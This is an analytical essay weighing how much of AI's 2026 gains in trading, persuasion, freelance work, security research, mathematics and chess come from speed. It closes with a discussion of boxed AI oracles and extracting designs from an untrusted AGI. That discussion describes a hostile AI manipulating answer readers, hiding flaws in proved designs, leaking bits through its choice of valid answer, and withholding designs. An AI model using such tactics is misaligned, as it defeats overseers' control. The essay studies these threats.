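Suppose a market maker is offering to sell units of a fund that tracks the American stock market, at $100.01 each. The price of a related contract in Chicago jumps, and the units are now worth $100.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If one of the nine comes first, it makes nine cents a unit at the market maker's expense, which economists call *latency arbitrage*. When all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses nine races out of ten. Market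 makers widen the spread to cover their losses, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), measured opportunities to profit from brief gaps between the prices of a fund and a futures contract that both follow the S&P 500 index. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that the two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute but not over a millisecond. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, so a firm that took 50 milliseconds to react could have caught a typical opportunity in 2005 but not in 2011. Opportunities stayed equally profitable over that period, because the profit depends on how far prices jump, not on how fast firms trade.

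Firms pay for speed anyway. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of £100 a day, and each can rent a faster connection for £30 a day.

| | B keeps the old connection | B rents the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old connection** | £50 each | A gets nothing, B gets £70 |
| **A rents the faster one** | A gets £70, B gets nothing | £20 each |

A and B each earn more by renting the faster connection, whatever the other does. Both therefore rent it, and each ends up £30 worse off than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading research, describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. The payoffs are the same whether the new connection saves a second or a millionth of a second, as long as its owner arrives first.

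*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures how common these races are. It uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, which include the losers' failed attempts to buy or cancel that ordinary trading records omit. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of them.

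The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that races total around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. An investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays a little over £3 in spread, about 53 pence of which covers losses from races. Stopping the races would therefore cut the spread by about 17 percent.

### Where thinking comes into trading

Very little of trading firms' speed comes from thinking. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed. Firms compete by sending signals over microwave links, building their trading rules into hardware and renting space beside the exchange's computers. In 2010 a private company built a $300 million cable that cut signal travel time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

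A language model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10 milliseconds per token, a thousand times as long as the 10-microsecond lead that can win a trading race. Such a model could design a trading strategy in advance, but it couldn't reason during the race. Faster thinking should matter more for news that takes some work to understand, such as a hundred-page company report. A model that reads the report in a minute can trade well before an analyst who needs an hour. Once every firm has a similar model, the firm whose model finishes a few seconds earlier takes most of the profit, but the total profit available from the report is no larger than before.

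Investors benefited from the change to computer trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites early evidence that the change narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, before firms began to compete over microseconds.

Recent research suggests that the profit from speed can also shrink. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies cryptocurrency traders who buy one currency through another when that costs less than buying it directly. They became faster over the years, but their profit per trade fell, perhaps because competition increased. It is harder to tell how common races between traders are today. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines orders that arrive within microseconds of each other at CME, a large futures exchange,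 and treats races as the leading explanation. The exchange's public data can't confirm this because they omit failed attempts.

An exchange could make tiny speed advantages almost worthless by collecting orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, then matching them all at once, as Budish, Cramton and Shim propose. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster would gain only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, about one time in 10,000. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) points out that established exchanges have a reason not to do this, because they earn money by selling faster access. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines another remedy, already in use on a blockchain, in which traders bid for the right to go first and so compete on price instead of speed.

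### Persuading people who read at human speed

Robin Hanson expected speed to be valuable in arguments as well as races. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

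The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The researchers also tested a slowed version of the AI, whose messages were about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to send. The last column of the table shows how much people's opinions changed compared with those of people who chatted about a neutral subject.

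| Persuader | Words per message | Time to reply | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 10 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 10 points |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | 14 points |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at their pace. Because the researchers shortened the messages and delayed them at the same time, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Length probably mattered more than delay. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and slowing the AI cut that number from about 37 to about 12. But the AI could send long messages only because it wrote quickly. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would have taken almost nine minutes.

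The reader's speed limits this advantage. The AI wrote hundreds of times as fast as the debaters but produced only about seven times as many words per conversation, roughly 1,900 compared with a coached debater's 280. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,900 words takes about eight minutes, more than half of a typical conversation. Making the AI another fifty times faster would save less than a second per message, or a few seconds over the whole conversation.

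The AI also had an advantage in quality over ordinary people. A random sample of the public, working as persuaders, moved opinions by about 5 points. The AI moved them by 10 points when it wrote at a human pace and by 14 at full speed. Quality may explain about half of the AI's lead over an ordinary person, but none of its lead over a coached debater. This split is rough, since ordinary people may also have written less than the debaters.

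The experiment's rules caused some of the human persuaders' slowness. The researchers stopped everyone from pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner with a folder of prepared answers could send long messages quickly without thinking any faster.

Fast argument is also less reliable than fast proof, because readers catch errors much less reliably than Lean does. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and were about equally persuaded by both. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth can therefore save time by not checking claims.

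Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence relative to a neutral chat, and one with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The researchers didn't test a slowed AI here, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from speed.

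### Reaching enough people

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

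If persuasion fades, a campaign should hold its conversations shortly before the vote, so the number of copies of an AI matters more than how fast each one thinks. A canvasser having back-to-back 14-minute conversations could talk to 34 people in an eight-hour day, so reaching a million voters would take about 29,000 working days. Ten thousand copies of an AI, working around the clock, could reach them in a day if a million voters agreed to talk.

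Few people might talk to a persuasive AI for long enough to be persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. AI does well at the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement needs only a moment of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get people into a 14-minute text conversation without paying them, and that online platforms may demand proof of identity before an AI can contact anyone.

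A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to find an audience, but its opportunities to persuade them still depend on what they want to discuss. Suppose a company set its chatbot to argue for a tax whenever the subject came up. A user who mentioned the tax once a month would hear the argument once a month, however fast the chatbot was.

Rival campaigns can also cancel out each other's gains. If both use AI, voters hear many more arguments, but the number of votes stays the same, like the prize in trading. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions an AI will argue for.

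### Freelance projects and the client's delay

Trading and campaigning employ few people compared with other online work. Dingel and Neiman, in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Thinking speed is the main limit on a much smaller share of jobs, though. The estimate includes most teachers and managers, for example, who spend much of their day talking to other people.

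*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much online work AI can do well enough to sell. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The AI's score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

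The best AI scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The rise to 15.8 percent reflects a better setup as well as better models. The testers gave the AI more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out.

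These scores measure quality, and they give little reason to think that slow thinking causes the failures. The Center for AI Safety found that the AI succeeded no less often on projects that take people longer. If slow thinking were the cause, the AI should have failed more often on those projects, since each had a 24-hour limit. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

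Even when the work is good enough, a client may not get it much sooner. Suppose a small company orders an animated advertisement. The table compares a freelancer who works eight hours a day with an AI that does the same work fifty times as fast.

| Step | Freelancer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The client decides who gets the job | 3 days | 3 days |
| First version | 1.5 days | 14 minutes |
| The client sends comments | 2 days | 2 days |
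| Revision | Half a day | 5 minutes |
| The client approves the result | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total** | **8 days** | **Just over 6 days** |

The whole project is only about 1.3 times as fast, because the client accounts for six of the eight days. The 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index does not reflect this delay. The index's projects come with complete instructions, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires human interaction and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results.

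A client could try to save time by having another AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that ranked the AI models in the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was badly misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it to notice this, which AI agents still did poorly.

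An AI could also save a round of comments by offering ten versions at once, although the client would have to review them all. Clients may instead use the extra speed to ask for more. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

A fast AI could be worth more to freelancers than the working time it saves, because they also compete for jobs. A freelancer who answers an advertisement within minutes, with a finished draft attached, may get the job before anyone else has written a proposal. If fifty freelancers do this, still only one can get the job, and the client may take longer to compare the drafts than the three days it used to take to choose a freelancer.

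## Are the gains due to speed, and would an AI of human ability share them?

The AI systems that proved theorems, wrote code and broke into networks in 2026 think quickly, but they also run in thousands of copies and know more than any one person, so we can't tell from their results how much speed contributed. A human-bounded AI would also be fast, and its owners could copy it, but its thinking would never be better than a person's. What it could achieve depends on which of these advantages produced the 2026 results.

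### Where discovery has accelerated

If AI speeds up discovery in a field, a graph of the field's discoveries over time should get steeper. This test is crude because it can't identify a cause, but it counts everything a field publishes, not just the successes AI companies choose to announce. The start of 2026 is a reasonable time to look for a change, since language models had made few notable discoveries before then.

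Security flaws show the sharpest acceleration. The table gives the number published for cURL (a data-transfer tool), OpenSSL (an encryption library), a browser and Microsoft's products. The last column adjusts for the 2026 figures covering only part of the year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times |
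| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 37 of Firefox's 342 and 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 are even partly credited to AI. Without those 37, Firefox would still have published 305 flaws in seven months, far more than in all of 2025. Either people often don't mention AI when they report flaws, or more people are looking for them.

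In the first half of 2026, the number of newly catalogued security flaws rose 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose only 10 percent. The gap may shrink, because exploitation often comes to light months or years after a flaw does. Many of the flaws AI finds are also minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

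Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but its progress is harder to count. The number of combinatorics papers posted online rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but papers vary too much in value for this to measure discovery. Famous open problems are a stricter test. By August, AI had helped to solve only two problems and half of a third from the best-known lists, too few to establish a trend. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the list appeared in 2000, and by the end of November AI had helped to settle another two, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis.

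*Optimisation*, which here means finding a more efficient way to do a fixed calculation, had not clearly accelerated by August.

| Record | Progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train a small language model (nanoGPT) | About 700-fold shorter since 2019 | Five improvements, a small share of the total |
| Time to train an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Now about 2 seconds | The latest record, 23 percent faster than the one before |
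| Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | 1.4 times as fast after four yearly releases | None |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change that made it 0.6 percent faster |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

The exponent in the last row describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows, and the best known method takes about *n*^2.3713. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a more efficient method, but it solves a different problem, so the theory of algorithms may have accelerated without affecting any of these records.

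### Why optimisation lagged behind

The slow progress in optimisation is puzzling because the work seems ideal for a fast thinker. The programs are already on the computer, and anyone can time them.

Differences in spending may be part of the reason. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million of AI use for finding and fixing security flaws. But people have also used large amounts of AI to try to improve the nanoGPT record, with little success.

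Optimisation may also be harder for language models. Someone hunting for flaws can succeed by finding any flaw in any program, while someone trying to set a speed record has to beat the best method anyone has found. OpenAI's model failed on most of the 4,000 problems it tried in October but still solved more than 200. If it had been given only one problem, it would most likely have failed. Fields with many targets will therefore seem to accelerate first, even if AI is no better at them than at other fields.

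Companies could be hiding progress in AI training, since they have little reason to publish a method that saves them money. The gains they do announce are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in the training of Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. That calculation must originally have taken only about 5 percent of the time. Secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, whose code is public.

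Weak data can also hide an acceleration. Gurobi publishes one release a year, so gains from 2026 may not have appeared yet. The nanoGPT record has improved steadily since September 2025 after eight slow months, and some contributors may have used AI without mentioning it. Weak data doesn't explain the lack of a visible acceleration in Stockfish, because testers play 20,000 games with every new version on the same machine.

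Stockfish's record may have more to do with how much computing it takes to test changes. *Useful data*, a collection of results from the project, includes a match of 25,892 games that measured the difference between two versions to within 2.25 rating points. Many proposed changes are worth only about one point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so measuring a change to within one point takes about 131,000 games. At three minutes a game, that would take one processor nine months. The project shares the games among many computers, but an AI that proposed fifty times as many changes would need fifty times as many games. Checking an optimisation therefore takes more computing than it appears to, which makes optimisation more like AI research than proof.

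### Tracing the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Claude took less than half an hour to solve a puzzle that had been open for over 25 years. The steps of the solution suggest that this success was not due to speed.

Websites prove their identity with calculations on elliptic curves, the same kind of equation as in the search for high ranks. In 2000 the American standards institute NIST published a set of curves for this purpose, each determined by a 160-digit binary number called a *seed*. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves it could break.

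*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) recounts the usual story that an NSA employee made the seeds by scrambling some English sentences and later forgot the sentences. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that one was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Searchers, including some Anthropic employees, looked for the sentences and found nothing. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who gave Claude the problem left out the story.

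*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Claude guessed the seeds came from a random-number generator in a 1990s programming library and wrote a program to look for traces of one. Some seeds, when split into blocks of 32 binary digits, had a zero at the start of every block. The odds of that happening by chance were 1 in 5,810, but a common generator called lrand48 produces exactly this pattern. Other seeds contained less of the generator's output, so Claude used a standard technique called lattice reduction to work out the generator's internal state. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock date was 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate generated from that starting value.

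A human expert who had guessed the right generator could have reproduced the seeds years ago, without lattice reduction, by trying every second of 1997 and 1998. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, and testing each one takes 36,840 steps of the generator, enough to produce 1,842 candidates of 20 bytes each. The whole search takes about 2.3 trillion steps, or 40 minutes on a computer that does a billion a second. Valsorda has since written a program that reproduces the seeds.

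People had lacked the idea, and a plausible but false story made them less likely to think of it. Claude's speed saved perhaps a few days of programming out of 25 years. Speed may have helped more if Claude rejected many other ideas first, since an expert who tested one idea a day would give up sooner.

Broad knowledge helped too. Claude traced another set of unexplained numbers, the starting points for calculations on six of the curves, to a little-known library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra. An AI of human ability might not have remembered that library, but at fifty times human speed it could have searched through many old libraries.

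Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, notes that Claude couldn't recover the seed of one curve, and that nobody knows why the original program skipped some candidates that would have worked. Valsorda and others tried several explanations, but none fitted. The reason may have been a bug in a program that no longer exists. If so, the information needed to find it may be gone, and faster thinking would not recover it.

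Claude's work on two other cryptographic methods depended more on money and persistence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and that each attack cost about $100,000. That is nearly $1,700 an hour for HAWK, which probably paid for many copies working at once. The models also needed urging, and Willison (2026) reproduces prompts in which a researcher complains that they assume the problem is impossible and don't try.

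### Chess players with more and less time

Chess allows a cleaner test because the same player can play with different amounts of thinking time. The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them, and one rated 200 points higher about 76 percent.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games between the same top grandmasters at about three minutes a move and at under 30 seconds a move. They used a chess program to count blunders, meaning moves that were worse than the best one by at least the value of a pawn and a half. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones, which Chabris and Hearst considered a substantial difference. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that it was small for a more than sixfold cut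 in time. Gobet argued that if grandmasters relied mainly on calculating ahead, their play should have suffered more. They seem to recognise most good moves quickly from experience.

However, the program caught only gross mistakes, and Gobet points out that top players lose more games through small ones that add up. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* avoids this problem by looking at results instead of single moves. It found that a top grandmaster who played half a dozen grandmasters at once, with far less time for each move, performed only slightly below tournament level.

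In the same figures, six times as much thinking time cut blunders by 27 percent, or about 11 percent per doubling. If that rate continued, a grandmaster with fifty times as long for each move would make roughly half as many blunders. Nobody has tested this, and a person would get tired thinking about one move for two and a half hours.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) comes close to testing a human-bounded AI. Its model learned to imitate human players, including their mistakes, with the time left on the clock as one input. Humans blundered in 11.6 percent of critical positions where they were actually short of time, and the model blundered in 11.4 percent of them. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the model's clock reading. Its blunder rate rose from 5.2 percent with a full clock to 8.8 percent with 2 percent of the time left. Raising the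 reading from 2 percent to a full clock, a fiftyfold increase, therefore cut blunders by about 41 percent, not far from the estimate for grandmasters.

When the model had more time, it predicted what a person with that much time would do, but didn't think for longer itself. An AI limited to human ability and built this way could play like an unhurried person at any speed, but it couldn't learn from human games how someone would play with a year for every move.

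Differences in skill matter much more than differences in time. Gobet repeats the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. The difficulty of the position also matters. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that in three-minute games, a slightly more dangerous position affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in available time.

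### Chess programs with more and less time

Chess programs gain more from extra time than people do, but for both, the gains shrink as more time is added. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) trained a small neural network and let it search different numbers of continuations before each move.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
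| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches raised the program from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a master, and the last 90,000 added only 137 points. *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, reports similarly shrinking gains for another program, which gained 144 points from the first doubling of its time and 51 from the eighth.

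Older comparisons suggest steadier gains. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. Programmers also found better methods during those years, so computing power may not account for the whole increase. A program that already finds the best move can't improve by searching longer. A contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) says that doubling the speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost nothing to the best programs.

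The Stockfish project has also compared speed with parallel work. One processor given eight times the normal time gained 218 points, while eight processors given the normal time gained 179, about 82 percent as much. The eight processors shared their findings in a single search, though, and eight separate copies that compared only their final answers would probably have gained less.

Another of the project's tests comes closest to measuring how well speed can replace quality. Stockfish 14 appeared several years before Stockfish 17 and plays worse given the same time. In fast games, the older version needed about six times as much time as the newer one to play as well. When the time limits were six times as long, it needed about sixteen times as much time as the newer one. If weaker systems elsewhere also need a larger speed advantage when there is more time to think, a fast AI of ordinary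 quality should compete better on short tasks than on long ones.

### Why returns differ between tasks

Chess has diminishing returns partly because looking further ahead takes much more computation. Stockfish 17 examines about 630,000 positions to look 20 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) and 6.3 million to look 30 moves ahead. Looking ten moves further takes ten times the work, and those distant moves change the decision less often.

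Tasks whose answers can be checked reliably follow a different pattern. Suppose a mind has the same chance of success on every attempt, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The table shows the mind's chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | After 50 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 99 percent |
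| 0.01 percent | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fifty-fold speedup makes the biggest difference in the second row, where it turns a likely failure into a reasonable chance of success. In the first row, the mind would soon have succeeded anyway, so speed only brings the answer forward. In the third, even 500 attempts usually produce no success. In practice, repetition helps less than this, because a mind that misses an idea once will probably miss it again. Copies of one model have the same problem.

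Extra attempts are much less useful without a reliable way to check them. A writer can produce fifty versions of a speech but still has to choose one, and the choice depends on the same judgement that produced the versions.

Better thinking can also save far more time than faster thinking. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about a trillion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million. A mind using the first method at fifty times human speed would still take about a thousand times as long as a human using the second.

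Language models also benefit from extra thinking, but the effect of time is harder to separate from the quality of the reasoning. Training models to reason at length may have made them reason better as well as longer, so the faster rise in Epoch AI's index that followed doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

### What a human-bounded AI would keep

The table judges how an AI would do if it had the abilities of a good specialist in each field, thought fifty times as fast and could run in many copies. Nobody has built such an AI, so these judgements are based on indirect evidence.

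| Field | How it would compare with today's models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising known proofs and porting programs | About as good | High |
| Finding software flaws | Nearly as good | Fairly high |
| Solving open mathematical problems | Worse, by an unknown amount | Low |
| Inventing AI training methods | Possibly better | Low |
| Freelance projects | Better quality | Fairly high |
| Persuasion | About as good | Moderate |
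| High-frequency trading | No real difference | High |

The case that speed explains the gains, and that an AI of human ability would share them, is strongest for formalising proofs and porting programs. People were already doing this work slowly and by much the same methods, so the AI would need speed and stamina more than new ideas. Lean or a test suite catches many ordinary human mistakes, and the work is easy to divide among copies of the AI.

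People also found serious software flaws long before AI did. A specialist who reads code fifty times as fast should find many more, particularly in old programs that few people have examined. Today's models have the added advantage of broad knowledge of programming languages and past flaws, but a fast reader could look up much of this. The number of flaws not credited to AI rose too, which suggests that more work of human quality can find more flaws, unless people used AI without mentioning it.

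Open problems are the hardest case to judge. The simpler human refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show that the argument was within human understanding, but the people who found them already knew that the hypothesis was false and had seen one way to prove it. As with the elliptic-curve seeds, a solution can be easy to confirm but hard to think of. A human-bounded AI could make fifty times as many attempts as one mathematician, and copies could make many more. The extra attempts would solve problems where a good mathematician has a small chance of finding the idea, but not those where the chance is practically zero. Nobody knows how many of AI's recent results fall into each group.

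In some fields, AI would do better if it matched human quality. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, an AI as good as the inventors of the human training method might have done much better than the models did, though it would still have had to wait for training runs. Human professionals completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, so an AI of professional quality should manage most of them.

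The AI was more persuasive than coached debaters mainly because its messages were longer and contained more facts. An AI with a good debater's abilities could also write such messages if it could find the facts quickly enough. In high-frequency trading, who trades first depends on connections and hardware, so a limit on the quality of the AI's thinking would make little difference.

These judgements all depend on where in the human range the designers set the limit. An AI limited to the abilities of an average adult could still copy files, fill in forms and test simple programs very quickly, but in mathematics it would first have to learn the subject. At fifty times human speed, ten years of study would take about ten weeks, but many people who study mathematics for ten years never prove an important theorem.

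## Could an AI confined to digital work be strategically decisive?

An AI may do useful work on computers without reducing the danger from advanced AI. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask whether an AI could carry out a *pivotal act*, an action that by itself greatly and lastingly reduces that danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the standard this high because he expects that many groups will be able to build an AI that could kill everyone. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he argues that a few careful projects could not stop somebody else from building one "3 months or 2 years later". He argues that a few major governments could not stop this either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

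### A box that only certifies theorems

Yudkowsky makes the sceptical case in a dialogue about the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, a design named after the standard axioms of mathematics. One character, Alice, suggests tighter and tighter restrictions on a very intelligent AI, and another, Bob, answers her.

Alice starts with an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safer than a *genie*, an AI that acts in the world. Bob asks how much safer it is once people use it for something important. A genie could build machines that protect humanity from later AIs. An oracle could match that by writing the code for a genie, but such an oracle would be just as hard to build safely as the genie. If an oracle is only slightly safer than a genie, the added safety doesn't make up for the lost usefulness.

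Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation to hide the hardware from it. Bob replies that the AI can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits, fixes when they arrive, and asks only which of two policies is better. But a hostile AI could still choose the policy that made a hostile future more likely without anyone being able to tell.

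Finally, Alice has people choose a theorem in advance. The AI writes a proof, a checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof, and the AI can't get a false theorem past the checker. Bob accepts that this might be safe, but calls it useless.

Alice suggests asking the box about the Riemann hypothesis, and says it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob doesn't see how that saves the world. He says most of the work at MIRI is thinking up the theorems. Researchers there hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and when they do, they settle it within about a week. If they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by a week or a month.

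The formula for partial speedups gives the same result. If proving chosen theorems takes 2 percent of a field's time, a box that proves them instantly makes the field only 1.02 times as fast.

Alice could get more from the box by letting it propose theorems, such as the outline of a new AI design with a proof about how it behaves. Bob objects that this gives the AI a wide choice again. The proof would show that the design has the stated property, but a hostile AI could choose a design that also has a hidden flaw nobody had thought to rule out.

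### If one proof could save the world

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which Yudkowsky sounds much keener on theorem-proving. He says that if a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world, building an AI to write it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He gives the example of aliens promising to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers.

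Such an AI might be easier to make safe because it might not need to understand much. Yudkowsky thinks it could succeed by remembering many common proof patterns and searching very deeply, without the general reasoning people use to do mathematics, make tools and deal with each other. He isn't sure, since proving theorems involves pursuing goals, and he says he wouldn't know how to build even this AI without killing everybody.

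The two statements are consistent. The remark to Ngo is about what people should do if such a theorem existed, and the claim in the dialogue is that nobody knows of one. Anyone who wants to answer Yudkowsky therefore has to find a problem with a checkable answer that would change the world's situation.

### Getting a design out safely

Someone who needs a design can't do much with a yes or no. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a way to extract a design from an untrusted AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do nearly all the thinking that people can.) The method starts with yes-or-no problems in the class *NP*, where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, anyone can check that 8,051 isn't prime by multiplying 83 by 97.

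Reading the evidence is risky when there is more than one correct answer. If 1,024 different designs meet a specification, the AI can send a ten-bit message through which one it chooses. The proposal is to ask for the shortest design, and for the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, so that only one answer is acceptable. People can find it by asking whether there is a valid design that starts with 0, then one that starts with 00, and so on, with one question per bit.

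This requires a reliable "no" as well as a reliable "yes", and there is no simple evidence for a "no". The proposal uses *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with limited computing power asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions and will almost certainly catch it if it lies. In theory, this works for any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if solving it took an enormous amount of time. Nobody knows how much extra work the AI would have to do.

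The AI's only remaining freedom is to stay silent. It could withhold designs it doesn't like until people ask for one it does, which is a potentially fatal obstacle according to the proposal. People could put the same question to other AIs, or they could decide on all their questions beforehand, but that would require knowing in advance what would save the world.

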